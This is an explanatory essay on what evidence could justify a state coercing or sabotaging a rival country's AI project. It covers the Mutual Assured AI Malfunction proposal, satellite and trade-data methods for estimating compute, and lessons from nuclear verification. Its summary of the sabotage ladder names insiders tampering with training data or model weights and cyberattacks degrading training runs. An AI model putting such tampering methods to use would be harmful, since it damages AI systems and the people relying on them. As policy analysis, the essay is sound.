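# Public evidence and secret intelligence as grounds for coercing a rival's AI project

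## What counts as coercion against an AI project, and what evidence could justify it?

Coercion against an AI project is pressure by one state to make another stop or change its development of an AI system, ranging from threats and sanctions to sabotage and armed attack. States have long sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic work. Since early 2025, researchers and former executives have argued over whether governments will treat advanced AI the same way, and whether they should. Much of the argument is about evidence, because a government that attacks a rival's AI project must rely on beliefs about work it cannot inspect.

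Suppose a government announces that a laboratory in a rival country is weeks away from automating AI research, so that AI systems would design their successors without human researchers. It threatens to sabotage the laboratory's data centres unless the work stops, and refuses to say how it knows. The rival government answers that the data centres serve a national cloud-computing programme, and nobody outside the two governments can tell who is right.

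The accusation in this case is plausible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI systems begin to automate AI research. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, so officials have probably heard the argument.

### MAIM and its ladder

The best-known account of such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might build weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents. No promise of good behaviour would reassure those rivals, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks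 and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals could stop such a project, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. According to the theory, if every power expects a bid for dominance to be sabotaged, none will make one.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state moves first when it perceives a rival's project as an imminent threat, so a mistaken perception is enough to trigger action.

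Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures. The first is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) and hackers degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. Overt cyberattacks come next, for instance on a data centre's cooling or the power plant beside it. A physical strike on the data centre is a further step, which they think is probably unnecessary. The highest rungs are wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

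Espionage alone is not coercion, since the target faces no demand and the project keeps running. Preparing for a rival's success is not coercion either. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to rely on greater resilience, which requires no accusation and so no proof. Covert sabotage and anything more severe require a judgement about the rival, and who must share that judgement depends on the action. Hacking a training run to spoil it requires the approval of only a few officials, and MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, does not depend on anyone identifying the saboteur. An open threat or a strike needs an explanation that allies, voters and neutral governments will accept.

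Milder forms of coercion may not stay available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argues that this threat is not credible even now, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

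Hendrycks and colleagues write in the MAIM paper that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand transparency from its rival, including inspections, so that it need not rely on espionage alone to decide whether an attack is justified. In the opening case, the accuser would ask to inspect the rival's project instead of asking the world to trust its claims. Inspections would help an innocent rival a good deal, provided the inspectors could recognise automated AI research.

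MAIM is both a proposal and a prediction. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has declared it as policy, and Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. Their abstract describes MAIM as the situation AI superpowers are already in, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they wrote that they expect it to become the default and that the United States must make the threat clear. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reads the argument as a forecast of what frightened great powers will do. That forecast applies to American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, because Chinese and Russian officials have the same reason to fear an American project as American officials have to fear a Chinese one.

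Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this description and reject it, replying that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage in response is self-defence. Sabotage could be both coercive and self-defence, since "coercive" describes only the means. But self-defence justifies it only if the rival really is making such a bid, which the accuser has to establish.

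### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for an accusation can reach the outside world in four forms, which differ in how much outsiders can test for themselves.

| Grade | In the opening case | Who can check it, and how | What outsiders take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret intelligence | An agent's report from inside the laboratory | Cleared officials and legislators, and allied services that receive the report, can question the source's record | Everything |
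| Declassified claim | A statement that automated research will begin in March | Anyone can compare the statement with known facts, or wait for March | The source and the reasoning |
| Released evidence | An intercepted message between two engineers | Specialists can test its date, language and authenticity | How the government got it and what it left out |
| Open-source evidence | Commercial satellite images, power permits, published papers | Anyone with the skill can obtain the same material independently | Little about the material, though its meaning may be in dispute |

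Publishing a claim moves it from the first row to the second but does not prove it, though many people think it does. A press conference, a named official or a long unclassified summary gives sceptics nothing more to test if the underlying material stays secret. An official who stakes a reputation on a claim gives outsiders some reason to believe it, but they are still relying on trust in the official. A declassified claim becomes testable mainly when it includes a dated prediction, as the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did. Many accusations about AI won't be testable in this way, because the accuser means to prevent the predicted event. For example, if a laboratory is expected to automate its research in March and sabotage stops it, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right.

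Released evidence is better than secret evidence, but it can still mislead. In February 2003, Colin Powell used evidence of varying quality to accuse Iraq of hiding banned weapons in a speech to the UN Security Council. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs. He relied largely on a defector for his account of mobile biological-weapons laboratories, which he illustrated with drawings. Nine days later Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, told the Council that the movement of munitions in one set of photographs could just as easily have been routine. Blix could dispute Powell's reading because he had the photographs and inspectors on the ground. Outsiders had far less to help them check the defector's story, which was false.

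The accused government is usually best placed to check an accusation, because it knows or can find out what its laboratories are doing, but its word is also trusted least. Secret intelligence makes this worse, because the accused government cannot tell which observation to explain. If it knew that a large purchase of chips had caused the alarm, it could disclose the purchase contracts.

### Capability, intention and imminence

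The claim "They are about to automate AI research and dominate us" combines three allegations: that the rival can do this (capability), intends to (intention), and will do so soon (imminence). Good evidence for one may provide almost no support for the others.

Capability leaves the most physical traces, in chips, buildings and electricity, but these traces are ambiguous. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines a false positive in which American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a national cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja treat "intelligence recursion" as the activity to deter, and define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from research in which AI merely assists. Their definition would permit a laboratory where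 AI systems write most of the code while people choose the experiments. Fully autonomous research could use the same chips and power supply, so satellite images would not show which kind of research a laboratory is doing.

Intention is harder to establish, and on public statements alone it would be easier to make a case against the United States than against China. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, on how a temporary lead could become a durable advantage once AI helps to build better AI. Arnold observes that all the major American laboratories have named artificial general intelligence or superintelligence as their goal, while the top Chinese ones speak of national leadership in AI by 2030. Either government could fairly reply that a company's ambition is not a government's plan to subdue other countries.

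Hendrycks and Khoja propose judging a rival's intentions by its behaviour. If it hardens its projects against sabotage and ignores demands for transparency, despite milder measures against it, they argue that other states will have "ample confirmation" of belligerent intent. Hardening is weaker evidence than this suggests. A state threatened with sabotage will protect its data centres whether or not it is seeking dominance, and Barnett and Scher point out that laboratories need strong security anyway to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and other non-state groups. An example with invented figures shows how little hardening may reveal. Suppose a state bidding for dominance has a 90% chance of hardening its data centres, and a state with no such plan has a 70% chance. An observer who put the chance of a bid at 20% before seeing the hardening should then raise it to only about 24%.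 Refusing a reasonable offer of inspection would be stronger evidence, although states with ordinary military secrets refuse inspections too.

What the accuser must prove about a rival's intentions also depends on the danger alleged. Hendrycks and Khoja fear dominance, but they also fear that a laboratory could lose control of what automated research produces, which would threaten its own country's allies as much as its enemies. To allege the second danger, the accuser doesn't need to prove hostility, only that the rival intends to start such research and lacks adequate safeguards. That charge is politically milder but technically harder to prove, because outsiders would have to judge the quality of the safeguards.

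Imminence determines whether a state has time for anything gentler than sabotage. Estimates of that time vary widely. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks recursion could run its course in days or weeks, whereas they hold that most projections give it months to years. His critique, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), identifies as a key assumption that there is some level of progress a state can watch for and interrupt in time. Barnett and Scher likewise say that a state must detect and respond to dangerous work within the rival's breakout time, the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. The relevant facts are internal schedules and test results, perhaps known to a few dozen people, so imminence is the allegation most likely to rest on secret intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* makes "substantive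 evidence" of imminence one of the main reasons to consider deterrence at all.

All three allegations must also be true together. A government that is 80% sure of each one, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The allegations are linked, since a state that intends to dominate will build the means to do so, so the right figure may well be higher. But an accuser can publish excellent evidence of capability, convince others that it has read the satellite images correctly, and still have shown less than half of what it needs to show.

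### Legitimacy and escalation

"Legitimate" can mean that coercion is lawful, that it is morally justified, or that other governments and publics accept it. Coercion can meet one of these standards and fail another. Sabotaging a project that was about to endanger millions might be morally justified and still break international law, which has its own tests of evidence and imminence. A state might also use a forged intercept to persuade its allies to accept unjust coercion.

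For now, facts alone would not make coercion politically acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as security experts grasp the stakes, after which governments will find it easy to justify disruption at home and abroad. Until then, an accuser could prove every factual allegation in public and still be told that companies are free to automate research.

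Escalation, meaning a move by either side to a more harmful or more open form of conflict, is a separate matter from legitimacy. A state can secretly ruin a training run on the basis of a false report, which is illegitimate in every sense, yet avoid escalation because the victim may never notice. It can also publish conclusive proof and have its allies' support, but leave the accused government feeling that it must fight back or be humiliated. More public evidence can therefore make coercion more acceptable while also making escalation more likely.

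### The moral argument over publicity

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) offers the classic test of whether a government may coerce another without showing its reasons. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not openly declare the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. In an example close to MAIM, he asked whether weaker states may join forces to attack a neighbour that has grown frighteningly powerful but has not yet harmed them. He thought not, because announcing this policy would only prompt the stronger neighbour to strike first. Arnold describes a similar spiral between the United States and China, in which each expects an attack if it seems close to superintelligence and so has a reason to strike first. MAIM's defenders bet instead that an announced threat will restrain the rival.

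Kant's test applies to the policy and does not settle whether a government must also publish its proof in a particular case. The argument for publishing starts with the people who would be harmed. A large data centre may run hospital records and payment systems alongside an AI laboratory's experiments, and the people who rely on them had no part in the laboratory's plans. A government that is prepared to hurt them owes them reasons they can dispute. In the opening case, a customer of the cloud service could testify that the service exists, but people have no way to answer a government that says it knows and cannot tell them how.

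Publicity also catches mistakes. Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982) that secrecy damages the judgement of those who keep it, because it shuts out criticism and lets them settle into beliefs that an outsider would have questioned. This is a particular concern with AI, because many of the people who can tell automated research from a large but ordinary training run work in companies and universities and will never see the secret intelligence. Publicity doesn't always stop a government from acting on disputed evidence, though. Blix expressed his doubts about the Iraqi photographs publicly, and the invasion still began five weeks later.

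The case against publicity is that a warning can be true and urgent but impossible to prove in public. Jeremy Bentham, who wanted publicity for nearly everything a legislature did, made an exception where it would favour the projects of an enemy. That exception could cover many warnings about AI projects. If only thirty engineers know the date of an experiment, publishing the date may identify the one who passed it on. If the information came through an intrusion into the laboratory's network, the same access may be the means of sabotage, and disclosure would lose both the source and the means. Publishing evidence of a new training method might also let readers copy the method. Under a strict rule of "no public proof, no coercion", a government in this position would have to stand by while the danger it had correctly identified came about.

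That objection is serious, but governments tend to infer too much from it. It shows that an accusation can be true even if the government making it stays silent about its evidence. It gives outsiders no reason to believe the accusation, because a government with no source would give the same answer as one with an excellent source.

Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep particular facts secret if citizens and their representatives can openly debate when such secrecy is acceptable. A state applying this to AI would publish which activities it will sabotage, what standard of proof it requires, and who reviews the evidence, but would keep the evidence in each case secret. The main difficulty, which Rahul Sagar emphasized in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), is that the reviewers depend largely on the executive for information. Because they also work in secret,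 citizens cannot tell whether they are doing their job.

Coercion abroad adds two problems. The people at risk are mostly foreigners, whom a committee of the accuser's own legislature does not represent. The rule for when to coerce may also be secret. Hendrycks and Khoja defend strategic ambiguity about red lines as a starting point, with talks between governments to clarify them later, but Barnett and Scher say that deterrence needs red lines that are clear, monitorable and openly communicated to the other side. Ambiguity may well deter, but a government that keeps both its evidence and its rule secret gives up the compromise that made secret evidence tolerable and asks others to rely on trust alone.

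The most defensible standard of evidence probably rises with the harm the coercion would do. Secret intelligence can be enough to justify asking for an inspection, since a false alarm would mean only some loss of privacy and pride for the rival. It is a poor basis for a strike on a data centre, which kills people and cannot be undone. Covert sabotage is hard to place on this scale because the damage may be small and repairable, but the victim is never told of the accusation and so cannot answer it.

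## What can outsiders check about a rival's AI progress?

The building that houses an AI project is the easiest part to check from outside. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, in view of commercial satellites. Anyone can buy a recent, sharp image of a rival's data centre for a few hundred to several thousand dollars and count the cooling fans.

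### Estimating a data centre's size from its cooling

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, makes such estimates for sites in several countries, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how. Analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They distinguish a data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. They then count the cooling units, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The power that reaches the computers follows from a simple formula:

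IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. If analysts know who owns the site and when it opened, they can infer which chips it probably contains. They can then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips.

Epoch says the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate, because the same unit can run at different settings, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). Calculating capacity from the water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch had other figures to compare, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but Epoch had adjusted the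 model using those same values, which weakens the test. Epoch calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentified equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts could tell something was wrong because they knew what American data centres look like. A similar mistake at an unfamiliar Chinese site might go unnoticed for longer.

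Permits help catch such errors. American developers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the generators' number and capacity and sometimes include blueprints. Epoch had six figures for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. But permits describe plans, which change, and many governments do not publish permits.

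Images can also show that a company's claims are false or premature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what their owners and local authorities had published. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. It began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

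Someone hired an aeroplane to take the Memphis photographs, and a similar flight over a Chinese data centre would be difficult to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images could also have revealed the turbines, but it is cautious about estimates of power. It reports that Epoch's method gives roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, against a published figure of 300 MW. The study's author had worked on Epoch's project, so the two organisations' findings are not fully independent.

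The method also works in China, but with more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that now holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used American AI chip. Analysts judged that one building was running because its spinning fans left coloured smears in a satellite image. In March 2026 they judged that another was not yet at full capacity, because they saw no water vapour above its cooling towers and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. For a building still under construction, however, they multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by a reported occupancy rate for the whole district, and satellite images cannot confirm either number.

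### What an estimate of computing power leaves out

An illustrative calculation shows how much an outsider can learn from such work. Suppose analysts estimate that a site supplies 100 MW to its AI servers and that each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server's other equipment. Suppose also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

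100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the total lies between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Other assumptions matter as much as the fan count. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but nearly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a laboratory that trains with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the total. Even the lowest figure exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the level above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies. Outsiders could therefore say with some confidence that the site is big enough to train a very large model in three months.

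Outsiders could not tell whether the site is training a model. The same chips can train a model or run a finished one for customers (inference), and Epoch AI's data includes sites that do either. A record of the site's electricity use might help, since customer demand usually rises and falls with the working day. But the utility holds that record, and in much of today's training, a model attempts problems and learns from the results, which from outside looks a lot like inference.

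Outsiders usually learn what a site is for from people who know its owner's plans. TechNode (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. Even if this were certain, it would be only mildly reassuring, because automated AI research would also require inference, to run many copies of a model as researchers. An inspector who confirmed that no training was taking place would still need to know what the models were working on.

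Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a data center. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says that another large site in Inner Mongolia holds chips "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* likewise marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of a site in the United States. An accuser who doesn't know whose project a site houses has little basis for allegations about the project's purpose.

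Outsiders could answer some of these questions with better equipment if the host agreed to it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that, with serious effort, governments could within a few years be able to verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres. One scheme they describe would install special hardware in the data centres and build a jointly verified centre to run computations without revealing either side's secrets. A government that suspects a rival today has no such hardware in the rival's data centres.

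### Trade data, papers and released models

Analysts can use trade records to count chips without finding the buildings that house them. Customs offices at both ends of a shipment publish figures, which analysts can compare. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. That is reasonable, but the mismatch shows that someone's records are wrong and doesn't show who received the servers.

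A sudden rise in trade can be even harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 were 366% higher than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware noted two possible explanations, which could both be true: Malaysia was building a cloud-computing industry, or traders were using the country to send restricted chips to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, in total, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. The paper uses indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips left legal channels, and reports on Chinese dealers to estimate how many were sold. The two results overlap, which is encouraging. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and the paper allows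 for anything from 10% to 80%.

Documents that identify particular chips cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The purchases prove that restricted chips get past the export controls, but an accuser can learn almost nothing from them about whether a Chinese laboratory could automate its research. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another attempt to count the country's chips from public sources, expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. If it does, outsiders cannot compare that estimate with their own.

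Technical papers contain information that satellites cannot collect, and outsiders can test some of it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 37 billion parameters active at a time, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek said the main run and its follow-up stages took 2.8 million chip-hours. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives about a third of a chip's 16-bit capacity, which is an ordinary level of use, so the claim is plausible. Readers can also confirm the model's size, because DeepSeek released the model, but they have to trust the company about the amount of text and the hours.

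Outsiders can run similar checks on claims that no company has fully documented. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses technical papers, public disclosures and supply-chain data to examine leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's AI systems. It also examines whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it says it did. Such checks can expose impossible claims, but a claim that passes may still be false.

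Tests of released models come closest to measuring the ability that worries MAIM's supporters. An outsider can give a model AI research problems and see how many it solves and how much human help it needs. If a company has published the model's weights, anyone can download them, repeat the test and retrain the model to see whether it can do better. The company can limit or withdraw testers' access to a closed model. American officials already use tests of released models in their case against Chinese firms.

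A model's test score measures a system that the laboratory was willing to release, usually some months after building it. The laboratory may keep a stronger model for its own research. Good test results are therefore fairly good evidence that a laboratory has at least that much capability, but poor results are weak evidence that it has no more. If an accuser says that the dangerous system is an unreleased one, outsiders cannot test the claim.

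### Can anyone see a breakthrough coming?

Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers argues that these gaps could defeat MAIM. Three of his objections concern whether states can see what their rivals are doing. (A fourth, that the spying itself may provoke a rival, concerns escalation.)

Arnold's first objection is that MAIM relies on poor proxies for progress. States can track chips, data centres and computing power, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it for considerably less than leading American models cost, and its release alarmed investors. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief* in which senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. The report cites this as a sign that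 American intelligence agencies had given no warning of it.

The figures for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, support him. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would need about 3 MW at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip in the earlier example. The Federation of American Scientists' study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones are hard to recognise, so an analyst searching satellite images for a Chinese breakthrough would have had no reason to look at a 3 MW cluster. The figure covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek's whole effort, including earlier research and experiments, was larger.

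DeepSeek's public releases gave outsiders good reason to expect something like R1. The company had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published the V3 report in December, weeks before the markets fell. The surprise suggests that too few people in Washington were reading Chinese technical papers, which is easier to fix than a lack of public evidence. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, outsiders would no longer be able to see such advances coming.

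Arnold's second concern is speed, because a sudden breakthrough could leave a rival almost no time to notice it and respond. Open-source methods are slow even compared with ordinary construction. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of the Horinger campus, where work began in October 2023, which is enough to follow a building that takes two years to complete. But a laboratory could begin automated research by starting new software in a building that analysts had already photographed, and the next photograph would look the same. If recursion took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, outsiders might see its results in released models before it was over, but they would see nothing in time if it took days.

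The third objection is that development will be dispersed across many laboratories and work sites. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. An analyst counting chips inside China would miss such a project, and Epoch AI says its smuggling estimate does not cover Chinese customers' use of data centres abroad. Arnold notes that MAIM's proponents expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less centralisation, but he objects that such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

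Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they deny that MAIM is the cause, because any race to superintelligence would have the same problems. They argue that without an agreed system, fear would drive states to act early or by mistake, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war. In their view, MAIM would at least add inspections, graduated measures and talks about red lines.

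MAIM's defenders are right that the problems Arnold describes would exist without it. But this does little to help a government that must decide whether a particular laboratory is close to recursion. If observation is as poor as both sides say, the government has reason to prefer measures that do not depend on judging this correctly, such as greater resilience or a request for inspections.

### What laboratories say about automated research

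Public evidence about intelligence recursion comes mainly from the laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced that the company had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

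Both companies relied on their own measurements, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't recalculate the 26% without seeing the work and deciding what counts as leading it. They also can't compare the two companies, because one reports a share of its work and the other reports a kind of task.

Neither statement describes fully autonomous research. People supervised the work Claude led, and OpenAI said people still set its research priorities. A hostile reader could still cite the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months as evidence of rapid progress towards full automation. A Chinese official could add that American executives have publicly discussed what might follow. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing "a decade’s worth of research in a year, or a month".

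Such statements deserve some weight because they come from the people best placed to know, and because a company that reports faster automation than its rivals risks regulation as well as attracting investment. But on balance the incentives probably favour optimism, since investors and talented engineers want to join the company that is ahead. A company is therefore more credible when it says that people still do most of the work than when it says they no longer do.

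Coercion would change those incentives. If governments treated a laboratory's progress report as grounds for sabotage, its lawyers would soon advise it to publish less, or to define "leads" in a way that lowered the reported percentage. The reports are useful partly because nobody has yet used them to justify an attack. Even if a report helped a government make the case for one, that government might then lose its best public source on automated research.

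### Are American projects easier to accuse?

American AI projects are easier for outsiders to check than Chinese ones in several respects. American counties publish building permits, utilities announce how much power they will deliver, and executives describe their plans on social media. A Chinese official could cite these sources in a public case against an American project. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites are in the United States. Arnold adds that American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although that mainly helps spies.

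American AI projects are also larger than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's Horinger campus has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site. If outsiders find more alarming evidence about American projects, that is partly because the projects are larger, not only because they are more open.

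Outsiders can learn more about a Chinese laboratory's finished models than an American one's, but less about its buildings and ambitions. Leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models' weights, which Arnold counts as an advantage for American intelligence, and many publish detailed papers. Leading American companies mostly keep their weights private. Some Chinese records are still open to outsiders. C4ADS found university purchases in such records, and a local government notice helped Epoch date one of the buildings at Horinger.

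The imbalance matters most for evidence of intention and imminence. A Chinese accuser can quote an American company's own account of how fast it is automating research, but an American accuser is more likely to need a secret source for the same allegation against China. If international opinion demanded public proof before any coercion, the rule would restrain the United States more than China, and the country that published more about its AI would be the easier target. This is a real drawback of a strict publicity rule, and American officials would probably raise it. Openness also helps the United States, however, because an open project can answer a false accusation more easily. A company that has published its permits, power contracts and test results can cite them when a rival misreads a satellite image.

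### Deception, misreading and the nuclear record

A state that fears sabotage has good reason to mislead observers, and Arnold expects it to understate its progress, perhaps by releasing false information while maintaining strict secrecy. Companies, by contrast, often exaggerate their progress. Khazna's announcement made its data centre look months closer to completion than it was, so an analyst who relied on the announcement would have overestimated the speed of the Emirati build-up.

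Physical evidence is harder to fake than a press release, but it is not always hard to hide. Some standard Amazon data centres show no obvious cooling fans from above, yet according to Epoch AI they can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A state could also spread its chips among small sites, or put its substations indoors, as builders in China often do already. Satellites also pass overhead at predictable times. India hid preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests from American reconnaissance satellites partly by working at night and avoiding the hours when they passed.

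Honest mistakes are probably the more common danger, and independent analysts of nuclear weapons have decades of experience with such mistakes. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces these analysts' work to groups in the 1980s that wanted to hold Cold War governments to account. The Natural Resources Defense Council, for example, produced an early series of reference books on the superpowers' arsenals. Commercial satellite images made the work easier from the 1990s. False American and British claims about Iraqi weapons then gave more people a reason to check governments' claims for themselves.

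Outsiders have had their best results counting large objects in satellite images. In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen, and the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami. Some Chinese commentators suggested the sites were wind farms. Other analysts could buy the same images and check, and the Pentagon described the silo fields in its report on China that autumn.

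Outsiders' estimates of what they could not see have fared worse. In 2011, a team of Georgetown University students led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's network of military tunnels and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Other independent analysts quickly disputed the figure, and in 2020 the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s. The tunnels existed, but the team could not reliably infer from their length how many warheads they held. Inferring automated AI research from the size of a data centre is similarly unreliable.

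Public evidence also lets outsiders correct officials. In 2011 news reports said that UN nuclear investigators suspected a building in Hasakah, in north-eastern Syria, because its layout resembled a design for a uranium enrichment plant. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in open-source analysis, and others argued that it was a cotton-spinning mill, and the suspicion faded. They could do this because the building's location was public and they could examine it themselves.

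The field has critics, including some of its own members. Al-Sayed and colleagues warn of a "selective gaze", in which analysts, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, study the countries that already worry Western governments. An official voices concern about a site, analysts buy images of it, journalists report the findings, and politicians call for an investigation, which leads to new questions and more images. People in this cycle assume that anything hidden must be suspicious. Even if each analyst is careful and accurate, the public may get a distorted picture because nobody examined the other side's sites as closely.

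In AI research, this bias varies by topic. Epoch's data-centre project mainly covers the United States, which has most of the large sites and public records. Research on smuggled chips is almost entirely about China, because American law defines the offence. Someone who read only the smuggling research would learn a lot about how Chinese laboratories get their hardware and very little about what American laboratories do with theirs. Critics can find errors in an estimate when its methods and data are published, but correcting the choice of target requires analysts elsewhere with the money and skill to study different sites.

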